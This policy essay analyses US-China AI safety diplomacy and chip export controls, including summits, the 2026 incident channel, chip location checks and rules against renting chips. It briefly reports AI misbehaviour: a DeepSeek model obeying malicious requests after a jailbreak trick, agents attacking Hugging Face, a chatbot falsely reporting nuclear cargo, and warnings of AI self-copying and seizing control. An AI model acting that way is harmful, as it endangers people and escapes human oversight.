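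The test is also awkward for Beijing, because it applies to both sides. The centre notes that, as of May, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. According to 80,000 Hours, the Chinese government told its companies to hold off to protect the domestic chip industry. The Fudan researchers reply that accepting Washington's conditions for the sales would mean recognising American authority over the supply chain. That is a serious objection to the terms, but it also suggests that the grievance is as much about who makes the rules as about access to compute, and that more licences alone wouldn't settle it.

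Cai argues that Washington has tried to limit how capable Chinese AI can become. In the first Trump term, she says, it focused on which Chinese companies might obtain a given technology. Under Biden, it focused on what determines the capability of Chinese AI, and placed controls along the whole chain from chip design and fast memory to model training. She thinks the target was "the entire process" by which China produces frontier AI. The promised "small yard, high fence", which meant strict controls on a few technologies, kept expanding. In the second Trump term, the contest spread to third countries, as Washington urged them to adopt American chips, models and standards together.

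If Cai is right, a safety rule that capped capability would mean asking China to agree to a second limit while it was still resisting the one Washington had already imposed. This is the most persuasive version of the containment argument because it doesn't depend on anyone lying about safety.

Neither Cai nor the Fudan researchers conclude that China should stay away from cooperation. Cai looks for subjects, such as common methods for evaluating models and human control of nuclear weapons, on which the two countries could cooperate without either having to open its most sensitive technologies. Nothing on her list would slow either country down, which is roughly what one would expect from the illustration.

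### The American reply

The American reply is that a lead allows time to test dangerous models. Anthropic's May paper adds that governments may hesitate to regulate in a close race for fear of falling behind. In the illustration, a leader six months ahead could pause for six months before the follower caught up, or for 24 months if controls slowed the follower to a quarter of its normal pace. Amodei calls this "breathing room", as quoted in Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

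Supporters also say that a one-sided slowdown would be dangerous because the lead would pass to developers who take fewer precautions. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Many Chinese companies also publish their model weights, which lets anyone remove any safeguards.

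The DeepSeek comparison is better evidence than the absence of published results, because the testers measured what the models did, and a laboratory that publishes nothing may still have run tests. Anthropic competes with these companies, though, and an American lead does not guarantee care, since the July attack on Hugging Face came from American agents. Still, the reply addresses a real weakness in the Chinese argument, which barely covers what should happen if one side slows down and the other doesn't. In the illustration, a slowdown by the leading side alone closes the gap in 12 months and then reverses it.

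Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, criticized the paper in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. He questioned seven of its assumptions, including that close competition makes developers less responsible. He doubts that a large American lead produces safer outcomes, and cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors increases risk when capabilities are low but reduces it when they are higher. That result is about how many teams compete, not how far ahead the leader is, so it supports his doubt only indirectly.

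Ding's objection to the timetable is stronger. Anthropic's case for urgency depends on transformative AI arriving by about 2028 and reaching armies within weeks. Ding says people have been predicting the technology within two years for as long as he has worked in the field, and that electricity took decades to change how militaries operated. If the main benefits of AI are ten or more years off, a lead of a year or two now is less valuable, and the drawbacks of the controls matter more, because China has time to build a chip industry beyond the reach of American rules.

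Ding's historical evidence fits economic and military power well, but it fits accidents less well. The danger that Amodei described in September, a swarm of agents that hijacks computers, could arise before factories or armies reorganise. Ding was writing in May, before the Hugging Face attack.

Washington might also never use its lead to slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people there how far ahead was far enough. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer, but the implicit one was that a larger lead was always better. People kept citing Chinese advantages that had little effect on the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but can't turn the surplus into AI without more advanced chips and memory. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

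*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) describes how American officials also based policy on a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" during the Cold War, Soviet leads that turned out to be fictional. A country that tends to overestimate its rival will rarely feel that it can safely slow down.

Nobody Qian spoke to could say how large a US lead would have to be before the country could slow down, and this matters more to the Chinese argument than any estimate of the gap. A lead can give the United States time for safety work, but only if it slows down at some point instead of always seeking a larger lead. From Beijing, a lead held in reserve for safety looks the same as one held for its own sake. An American government could show the difference by committing in advance to slow down once its lead reached a stated size.

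### What would cooperation consist of?

Lizzi C. Lee asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts frontier compute. According to ABC News, she also said that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it. The easier part of her question concerns cooperation that creates no chokepoint, which can go ahead under the controls. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, neither of which requires any transfer of chips.

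Agreeing to slow down is the harder part, because China would have to limit its own AI development voluntarily while US chip controls continued to restrict it. China would also have to trust that American companies, which have far more compute, were keeping their side of the agreement. In principle, the United States could ease the controls as China accepted limits that outsiders could check. But that would abandon the premise that the controls stay in force and give up the leverage that Anthropic wants the US lead to provide.

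The controls might do the most damage to cooperation on checking such limits. Ding says tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if on-chip verification becomes a useful method of governing AI. On-chip verification means building features into chips that let outsiders confirm what the chips have been doing, for instance that nobody has used them for a forbidden training run. American designers could put such features into American chips, but not into Huawei's. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will still supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. The Fudan researchers report that Chinese-made accelerators already took more than 41 percent of domestic shipments in 2025. Ding allows that the controls might be worth the harm to cooperation, but objects that Anthropic doesn't acknowledge it.

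## Does Beijing reject AI safety cooperation, or only some American proposals?

China's government has endorsed several statements on AI risk since 2023, including a UN resolution that the United States drafted. It has not joined others, and in 2025 it responded to an American proposal about chips by summoning Nvidia for questioning. All of these proposals came after the first chip controls of October 2022, so the existence of the controls alone can't explain why Beijing accepted some and refused others.

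### Statements Beijing signed

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. It warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China signed even though Washington had tightened its chip rules two weeks earlier. China's representative, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, came close to raising the dispute when he said that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI regardless of their size.

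China took part in only some of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, Britain gathered a smaller group of governments and AI companies, who agreed that governments should help test new models. China could sign the summit's general warning about AI but was not included in the testing agreement. This is a real example of the exclusive groups that China complains about. It is not known whether Beijing would have accepted foreign testing of Chinese models.

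China also joined more than 120 other countries in co-sponsoring the American AI resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in March 2024. The resolution covers only non-military AI and combines safety principles with help for poorer countries, a theme China favours. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. Neither resolution is binding, so they are better evidence that the two governments wanted to be seen cooperating than that either would accept a real constraint.

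The agreement on nuclear weapons is more specific. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. On 16 November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over that decision, and both governments' readouts included the point. Xi also criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fence" at the meeting. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

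Xi probably gave up little by agreeing to the Lima statement. It has no means of checking compliance, and neither government had said it wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. But it was an American request about a dangerous use of AI, and Beijing accepted it within about six months.

Beijing has also discussed AI with American allies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs held an AI dialogue with Britain in Beijing in May 2025, and its arms control department led the Chinese side. Three months earlier, China had signed the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

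### A dialogue inside the trade talks

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks began in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations between Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence at the end.

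Four days later, a MOFCOM spokesperson said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", the regular channel for tariff negotiations between the two governments (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first only in that channel, because officials from both countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

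The trade channel has some advantages over the Geneva one, which the Asia Society says did not survive the change of American administration. He Lifeng is much more senior than the foreign ministry department head who chaired for China in Geneva. The September round of trade talks was the eighth, and both presidents care about the results. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that US-China risk dialogues last when they meet regularly, keep a narrow scope and give both sides something of value.

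They recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. But in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled a meeting under that agreement and suspended climate talks. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island. Beijing is evidently prepared to drop risk talks as a punishment, even when they are regularly scheduled. It has not suspended the AI dialogue in response to US chip controls.

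The disadvantage of the trade channel is that the same officials bargain about soybeans and rare earths, so either side could use progress on AI safety as a concession. It also brings the safety talks close to the dispute over chips. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), Wang Zhiyuan's commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Greer said export controls were not on the agenda. The commentary is not strong evidence of what an American official said, but the official Chinese list of results is consistent with it, since the list mentions neither chips nor export controls.

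Some American experts had wanted to keep safety talks separate from export controls. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution article, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended leaving export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the dialogue, and using it to exchange technical practices rather than negotiate a deal. If Beijing had believed that safety talks were pointless while the controls remained, it would have had good reason to insist on putting them on the agenda.

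### One dialogue with two names

The two governments published their summit results at the end of Xi's state visit. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed AI seventh. It announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same dialogue and channel in almost the same words but called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

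Trump prefers the American name. He thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and has said that all US documents will use the new term. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of term and that the parties could keep talking to "seek consensus". The Chinese text reads 尊重美方的提法, roughly "respects the American wording", which is polite but does not adopt it.

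Beijing has practical reasons to keep the older term "artificial intelligence", which its own laws, Xi's 2023 Initiative and the UN's discussions all use. In technical writing, "superintelligence" means only AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Read literally, the American name would exclude most of the incidents the channel is supposed to handle, but neither government seems to read it that way. The dispute over the name is therefore poor evidence that they disagree about risk.

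A bigger problem is that the White House did not define "incident", though the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). According to Wang Zhiyuan, the main unsettled question is who decides whether a threat is serious enough, and China wants to prevent one side from setting the threshold alone.

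Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, called for a fairly strict reporting channel. The two countries would agree on what counts as a major risk and on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information, and a government that failed to report would face consequences. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that there had been too little time in September to settle the details, which would have to wait until November. The article is commentary and doesn't bind any ministry, but it complains that the arrangement is too loose, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that safety cooperation is an American trap.

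Wang Zhiyuan also suggests why the two sides wanted a channel. He writes that, according to CNN, American special forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the spring because an AI chatbot had wrongly reported that it was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. A senior analyst rejected the chatbot's report at the last moment. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. The timing suggests a link, but the presidents had already agreed on a dialogue in May, and Wang Zhiyuan concedes that neither government has connected the two events. The story is more useful as an example of a mistake that a phone call could help contain.

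Washington has tried to keep the dialogue narrow. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, by contrast, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and said that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

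Trump made a complaint similar to China's. He told reporters on 26 September that "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He didn't make clear who "they" were, but like China's state newspapers, he suspected that talk of slowing down was aimed at his own country.

By November there were still few practical results. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue on 10 November but did not say whether the incident channel was working. UDN reported that the next exchange was set for 27 November and that officials were again preparing it within the trade mechanism.

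### Military texts Beijing did not endorse

In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, review them for legality and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Any country may join, and nothing in the declaration concerns chips. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but China had not.

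The declaration's content is unlikely to be the whole reason China did not endorse it, since China had demanded in its own 2021 paper on military AI that people be able to suspend weapon systems at any time. Beijing does not seem to have published a detailed objection, so explanations involve some guesswork. The most likely explanation is that American officials wrote the declaration and then looked for supporters, so by endorsing it China would have accepted a rival's text as the standard for its own army. China's army may also want to avoid commitments while it is catching up, though that would be awkward for a spokesperson to say.

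China's record is more confusing at a separate series of summits on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action. China's representative, Tan Jian, urged countries to oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI". At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said afterwards that China would remain open and constructive, and pointed to Xi's 2023 Initiative.

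The Seoul blueprint said that humans should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Xi affirmed that principle in Lima two months later, so Beijing had some other reason for not endorsing the blueprint. It may have disliked something else in the much longer document, or it may have wanted to settle a nuclear question directly with the United States, where Xi would appear as Biden's equal rather than as one of sixty signatories.

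At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of about 85 countries signed the text, and neither China nor the United States did. Since both rivals refused the same document, each was presumably protecting its own military freedom, which could also explain some of China's earlier refusals.

Beijing accepted a rule from Trump on military AI, if Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is right. He said the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

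### The network that left China out

On 20 November 2024, four days after the Lima meeting, the United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and research testing methods. The ten founding members were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

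China was not a member, and there is no public sign that the members invited it, so it would be wrong to say that Beijing refused to join. This case comes closest to the exclusive safety body that the wording of the 2023 Initiative seemed to anticipate. The members could argue that officials who share details of how to break a model's safeguards need to trust each other. That argument is reasonable for the most sensitive results but weaker for general measurement methods.

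In response, several Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, which presents itself to foreigners as China's equivalent of a safety institute. The South China Morning Post column *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026) describes similar work at Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which the Fudan University researcher Dai Jiarun co-founded. The lab is building the means for third parties to evaluate models. Its researchers warned that splitting the world's AI researchers into camps would erode the shared tests and evidence that regulators need. One columnist's tour can't show how good the testing is, but the researchers' complaint is that the system has too little foreign contact.

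### Chips that report their location

One way to do the location checks in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is to time a chip's replies to a server. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. A chip sold to a buyer in Singapore would attract attention if it always replied too slowly to confirm that it was there.

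This method shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. The key and the server would still belong to a company under American law, so a Chinese buyer might reasonably wonder what else the channel could be used for. The check is meant to catch smuggling, so it would reduce AI risk only if keeping chips out of China reduces that risk.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American rules. The regulator cited the demands in Congress for tracking functions and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It told the company to explain itself and submit documents. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. People's Daily then asked in a commentary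 how China could trust the company.

The evidence about the H20 itself was weak, since the regulator published no proof and the bill had not become law. Beijing also objected just as the controls were loosening. Washington had blocked H20 sales in April and agreed to allow them again about two weeks before the summons. A wish to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips would explain that timing, and it fits Beijing's later reluctance to let them buy the H200.

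Beijing's concern about future chips is much better founded, because a bill in Congress proposed the feature it feared. This refusal is the easiest to defend on its merits. It may still do harm later, because on-chip verification is harder to present as a neutral tool once location checks have been used to police smuggling.

### AI risk in China's own rules

Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. Much of the testing concerns politics. The national standard for these services, in force since November 2025, lists content that violates "core socialist values" first among the risks. An American safety researcher would not consider that the main danger, and a government's concern with censorship does not show that it also worries about AI escaping human control.

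But other Chinese documents cover the dangers that Amodei wrote about. In September 2024, a national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might copy themselves, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. A second version a year later added principles for grading risks. The framework is not legally binding, but it matters because an official committee listed loss of control as a risk in a document written mainly for Chinese developers.

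The party's top leaders have also raised AI's risks. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brings risks and opportunities that China has never faced before, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, asked for a "security barrier" around AI. He runs the country's counter-espionage service and has little reason to raise such concerns just to please foreigners.

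Chinese scientific bodies have also joined in, though they do not make policy. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* describes an initiative by 16 organisations. One speaker, Cui Yong of Tsinghua University, asked who is responsible when an AI agent makes a decision by itself.

Chinese leaders used the same language with Americans in 2026. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 23 October Wang Yi, now China's top diplomat, asked for more than Washington wanted to discuss. He repeated much of what Xi had said and added that the two countries should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for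 China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

This evidence makes it hard to argue that Beijing regards AI danger as an American invention. It does not prove that Chinese laboratories are careful, and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek suggest that at least one was not.

### The October export draft

On Friday 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the Utah news site KSL, the draft would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for places such as defence systems. It could restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) or with certain world-leading abilities. Two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, are above that size.

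MOFCOM said the draft restrictions would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Its spokesperson, quoted in Global Times, gave the example of AI that can write and modify malicious code by itself. Such a system could attack infrastructure and government networks, and terrorists or criminals might acquire it.

Five weeks earlier, in its reply to the American advisory on distillation, the same ministry had accused Washington of using security as a "pretext" for industrial monopoly. The draft rules out the broad version of that charge, that any government restricting AI technology for safety reasons must be hiding something. It doesn't show that the accusation about distillation was false, because distillation and malicious code raise different questions. But Beijing now needs to show what is wrong with a particular American measure.

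China can fairly argue that its export catalogue applies to every destination, whereas the American chip rules single out particular countries, China above all. It also promised to exempt technology that developers have already published, and to let exports connected with open-source development or Chinese-run data centres abroad go ahead upon registration. Washington could reply that it too leaves most trade alone, and that a rule aimed at one country is sensible if the danger comes from that country's army.

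The exemptions also weaken the safety case. If a company has already published a model that writes malicious code, a criminal can download it regardless of the catalogue. Parameter count is a crude measure of danger, because a smaller model that specialises in hacking could do more harm than a general one with three trillion parameters. The American chip threshold has a similar fault, since it measures a chip's speed and not how the buyer uses it.

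The rest of the list points to other motives. It includes 12 solar technologies, which have nothing to do with keeping AI under human control. China leads the world in making solar equipment and presumably wants to stay ahead. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told KSL that the draft could be seen as a response to Western restrictions on technology. If so, MOFCOM was using the language of AI safety partly to retaliate, and an American newspaper could make the same accusation against China that Global Times makes against Amodei.

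Beijing's list seems to reflect several motives at once. A government can worry about misuse while also wanting to keep an industrial advantage and respond to a rival's restrictions. If that is true of Beijing's list, it is probably also true of Washington's, and finding a commercial or strategic motive in an American proposal doesn't show that its safety reasons are false.

### The pattern and the exceptions

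| Proposal | Who made it | Tied to chip controls, or closed to China? | What Beijing did | What it said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, February 2023 | United States | Neither | Did not endorse | No detailed public objection |
| Hague call on military AI, February 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Neither | Endorsed | Oppose hegemony through AI |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | One session closed to China | Signed | Equal rights to develop AI |
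| UN resolution, March 2024 | United States | Neither | Co-sponsored | Followed with a resolution of its own |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | South Korea and partners | Neither | Did not endorse | Would stay open and constructive |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | United States | Neither | Agreed | Affirmed it in its own readout |
| Network of safety institutes, November 2024 | United States | Closed to China | Built a counterpart | General objections to exclusive groups |
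| Location checks on chips, from May 2025 | Members of US Congress | Tied to controls | Questioned Nvidia | Possible "backdoors" |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Controls reportedly off the agenda | Agreed | "Important pathway" |

Beijing accepted most of the proposals that were open to it and unrelated to enforcing the chip controls. It was most hostile to the one proposal that would have directly supported those controls. This pattern is easier to explain if Chinese officials judge each proposal by its effect on China than if they refuse to cooperate with Americans on safety in general.

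The two military texts are exceptions to the pattern. Both were open to China and unconnected with chips, but Beijing endorsed neither. Their subject alone can't be the reason, because China endorsed the Hague call and agreed to the nuclear statement. But they were more detailed than the Hague call, and China had less say over their wording than over the nuclear statement, which came from a meeting of two presidents. Bletchley is a smaller exception in the other direction, since Beijing signed although the hosts had excluded it from part of the summit.

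The accepted proposals also did not require China to slow down or admit inspectors, and nobody could penalise it for breaking its word. Some Chinese experts think such modest commitments are realistic. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects such as evaluation methods and joint exercises. American analysts expect little more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

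The table therefore doesn't include the most informative kind of proposal, a burdensome limit that would bind both countries equally and come without export restrictions. Washington has not offered one, and Trump has said he doesn't want to.

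## Did the chip controls cause Beijing to read safety proposals as containment?

The United States introduced its country-wide chip controls in October 2022, and the clearest Chinese accusations that American safety proposals are containment date from 2026. This timing is consistent with the controls having caused the accusations, but Washington had made hardly any proposals about AI risk before October 2022, so there is no earlier period with which to compare Beijing's reactions.

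The chip controls obviously caused the complaints about the controls. It is harder to explain why people in China make the same complaint about a slowdown or a testing scheme, neither of which stops anyone from buying chips. State newspapers do this far more often than ministries, so a good explanation has to account for that difference too.

### Four explanations

The chip controls may have caused Beijing to read American safety proposals as containment. After Washington cut Chinese companies off from chips in the name of security, Chinese officials may have concluded that its requests in the name of safety had the same purpose.

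Beijing's interpretation may instead come from an older doctrine. Chinese officials have long argued that the United States uses security as an excuse to keep other countries down through its dominance in technology. If that doctrine is the source, Beijing sees the chip controls as only a recent example and would have distrusted American safety rules without them.

The containment charge could also be a bargaining position. A negotiator might complain that the controls make cooperation impossible in order to get them eased in return for cooperating, without believing that the safety proposals are a trick.

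Beijing may instead be responding to what Americans say when it calls the proposals containment. Scott Bessent and Dario Amodei have both said that the United States must keep its lead in AI, and Amodei said so in the same essay in which he called for a slowdown.

| Explanation | Age of the wording | Proposals with and without a link to chips | When controls ease | When controls tighten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
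| The controls created the reading | Begins after October 2022 | Suspicion of both | Softer | Harsher |
| An older doctrine | Older than the controls | Suspicion of anything led by the US | Little change | Little change |
| Bargaining for relief | Appears around negotiations | Safety talks offered in return for chips | Softer, and China buys | Threats to leave the safety talks |
| Reply to American declarations | Follows speeches and essays | Suspicion where the author also wants a lead | No change while the speeches continue | No change unless new speeches come with it |

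All four explanations can be partly true at once. When Global Times attacked Amodei's essay on 13 September 2026, its editors could have taken their vocabulary from the doctrine, their grievance from the chip ban and their evidence from his sentence about widening the American lead. They may also have known that trade negotiations were a week away. We therefore need to ask how much each explanation adds and whether any of them fails.

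### The age of the wording

Some of Beijing's vocabulary predates the October 2022 controls, including Wang Yi's 2020 charge that security was a pretext. The phrase "exclusive groups" and the charge of malice appeared soon after the controls. The controls seem to have sharpened an existing doctrine.

But Wang spoke during the American campaign against Huawei. Examples of the doctrine without a recent provocation are much older, and even then there was usually an embargo of some kind. Until 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on technology exports to communist countries, including China, through a committee called CoCom. Chinese officials who remembered those restrictions already knew the idea of a technology blockade before the Biden administration.

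Old complaints about embargoes are different from suspicion of safety proposals. The June column in Global Times that warned about AI giants shouting "brakes" came more than three and a half years after the first controls. That delay is odd if the controls were enough to make Beijing read safety proposals as containment. Something else probably had to happen first, most likely that American companies began asking for slower AI and for tighter restrictions on China within a few months of each other.

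### Proposals with and without a link to chips

Beijing has accepted most of the safety proposals that were open to it and unrelated to the chip controls, and was most hostile to location checks on chips. This supports the narrow explanation that Beijing objects to the controls and anything that helps enforce them, and counts against the broader one that the controls made Beijing distrust American safety proposals in general.

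The incident channel of September 2026 is a fairly good test because the events came so close together. In a statement to Axios on 17 September, Bessent called the United States the leader in AI and offered to discuss shared risks with China. Three days later, in Manhattan, he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet answered. By 26 September China had agreed to a channel, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

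Bessent paired a safety offer with a boast about the American lead. If American declarations cause the containment charge, that combination should have provoked it, but the Chinese ministries didn't make the charge. The Chinese news site Guancha.cn put Bessent's willingness to discuss "common risks" in its headline and mentioned the boast only in the body of the article.

Newspapers treated Amodei differently, but his essay is a poor test of the explanations because it contained both a chip ban and a wish for a larger lead, and either could have prompted the editorial. The June column is a better test because the worldwide slowdown it attacked didn't include a chip ban. The columnist's suspicion can't have come from the content of the proposal, so he must have already held it, whether because of the doctrine, the record of the controls or Anthropic's earlier lobbying.

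Beijing's reaction to a safety proposal may depend as much on who makes it as on its content. China's ministries have to negotiate with Bessent and gain something if the talks go well, whereas nobody in Beijing has to negotiate with Amodei.

### When the controls eased: the H200

The main easing of US chip controls in 2026 came in January, when the US government decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence. Under that decision, the government receives a share of the revenue and the chips undergo American testing.

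The Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers by mid-May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. They could buy up to about 750,000 chips in total, but Nvidia had delivered none by 25 May.

On his way home from the summit, Trump blamed Beijing, saying that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. He first said that the subject had not come up in the talks, then said that it had. The Fudan researchers object that Americans who talk only about Chinese reluctance risk "mistaking effect for cause", because the licensing terms and security reviews gave buyers good reason to hesitate. Both accounts can be right, since the American terms made Beijing's reported instruction to wait easy to justify.

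Six months later the chips were still selling badly. On 20 November Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" and said China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes him and describes the orders as plunging, but his remark implies only that they were few. Bessent also had a reason to stress weak demand, because his government had just tightened the rules and unsold H200s made its policy look generous.

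If the controls created the containment reading, Chinese criticism of American safety proposals should have softened after the January easing. Instead, the harshest examples came in June and September. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Washington was taking a harder line elsewhere. Before the May summit, the White House had issued a memorandum accusing mainly Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and a House committee had advanced the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machinery to China. Officials in Beijing might therefore not have seen US policy as easing overall.

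The H200 episode is stronger evidence against the bargaining explanation. If officials complained about the controls to get chips, they should have accepted the H200s. They may have been bargaining for chipmaking machinery instead, since it would do more than finished chips to help China build its own chip industry. But no Chinese official seems to have publicly offered cooperation on AI safety in return for machinery either.

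The older doctrine, that American technology comes with American control, best explains the refusal. People who believe it see a chip that the US government taxes and inspects on its way to China as more evidence for it.

The easing of the controls may also deserve some credit for the two presidents' agreement in May to restart talks on AI. But the Geneva talks went ahead in 2024 while the controls were tightening. They lapsed with the change of government in Washington, a risk RSIS had warned of a week after the Geneva meeting, and there is no sign that Beijing walked out over chips.

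### When the controls tightened: November 2026

Until November 2026, a company headquartered in China could not legally buy the best American chips, but it could apparently rent them. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's export office, BIS, banned exporting these chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the ban covered a Malaysian data centre that rented computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

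On 16 November BIS posted a rule to stop the renting. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is roughly 760 H200s, a small number for frontier AI. Data centres with digital links count as one, so an owner can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that most exports of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, and that BIS may impose import restrictions or other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion.

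BIS also claims that the ban on renting has applied since 2023. Lawyers at National Law Review mocked this, because many companies had openly built businesses on the opposite assumption. The claim won't help American officials persuade Beijing that the rules are narrow and predictable.

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government formally published it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

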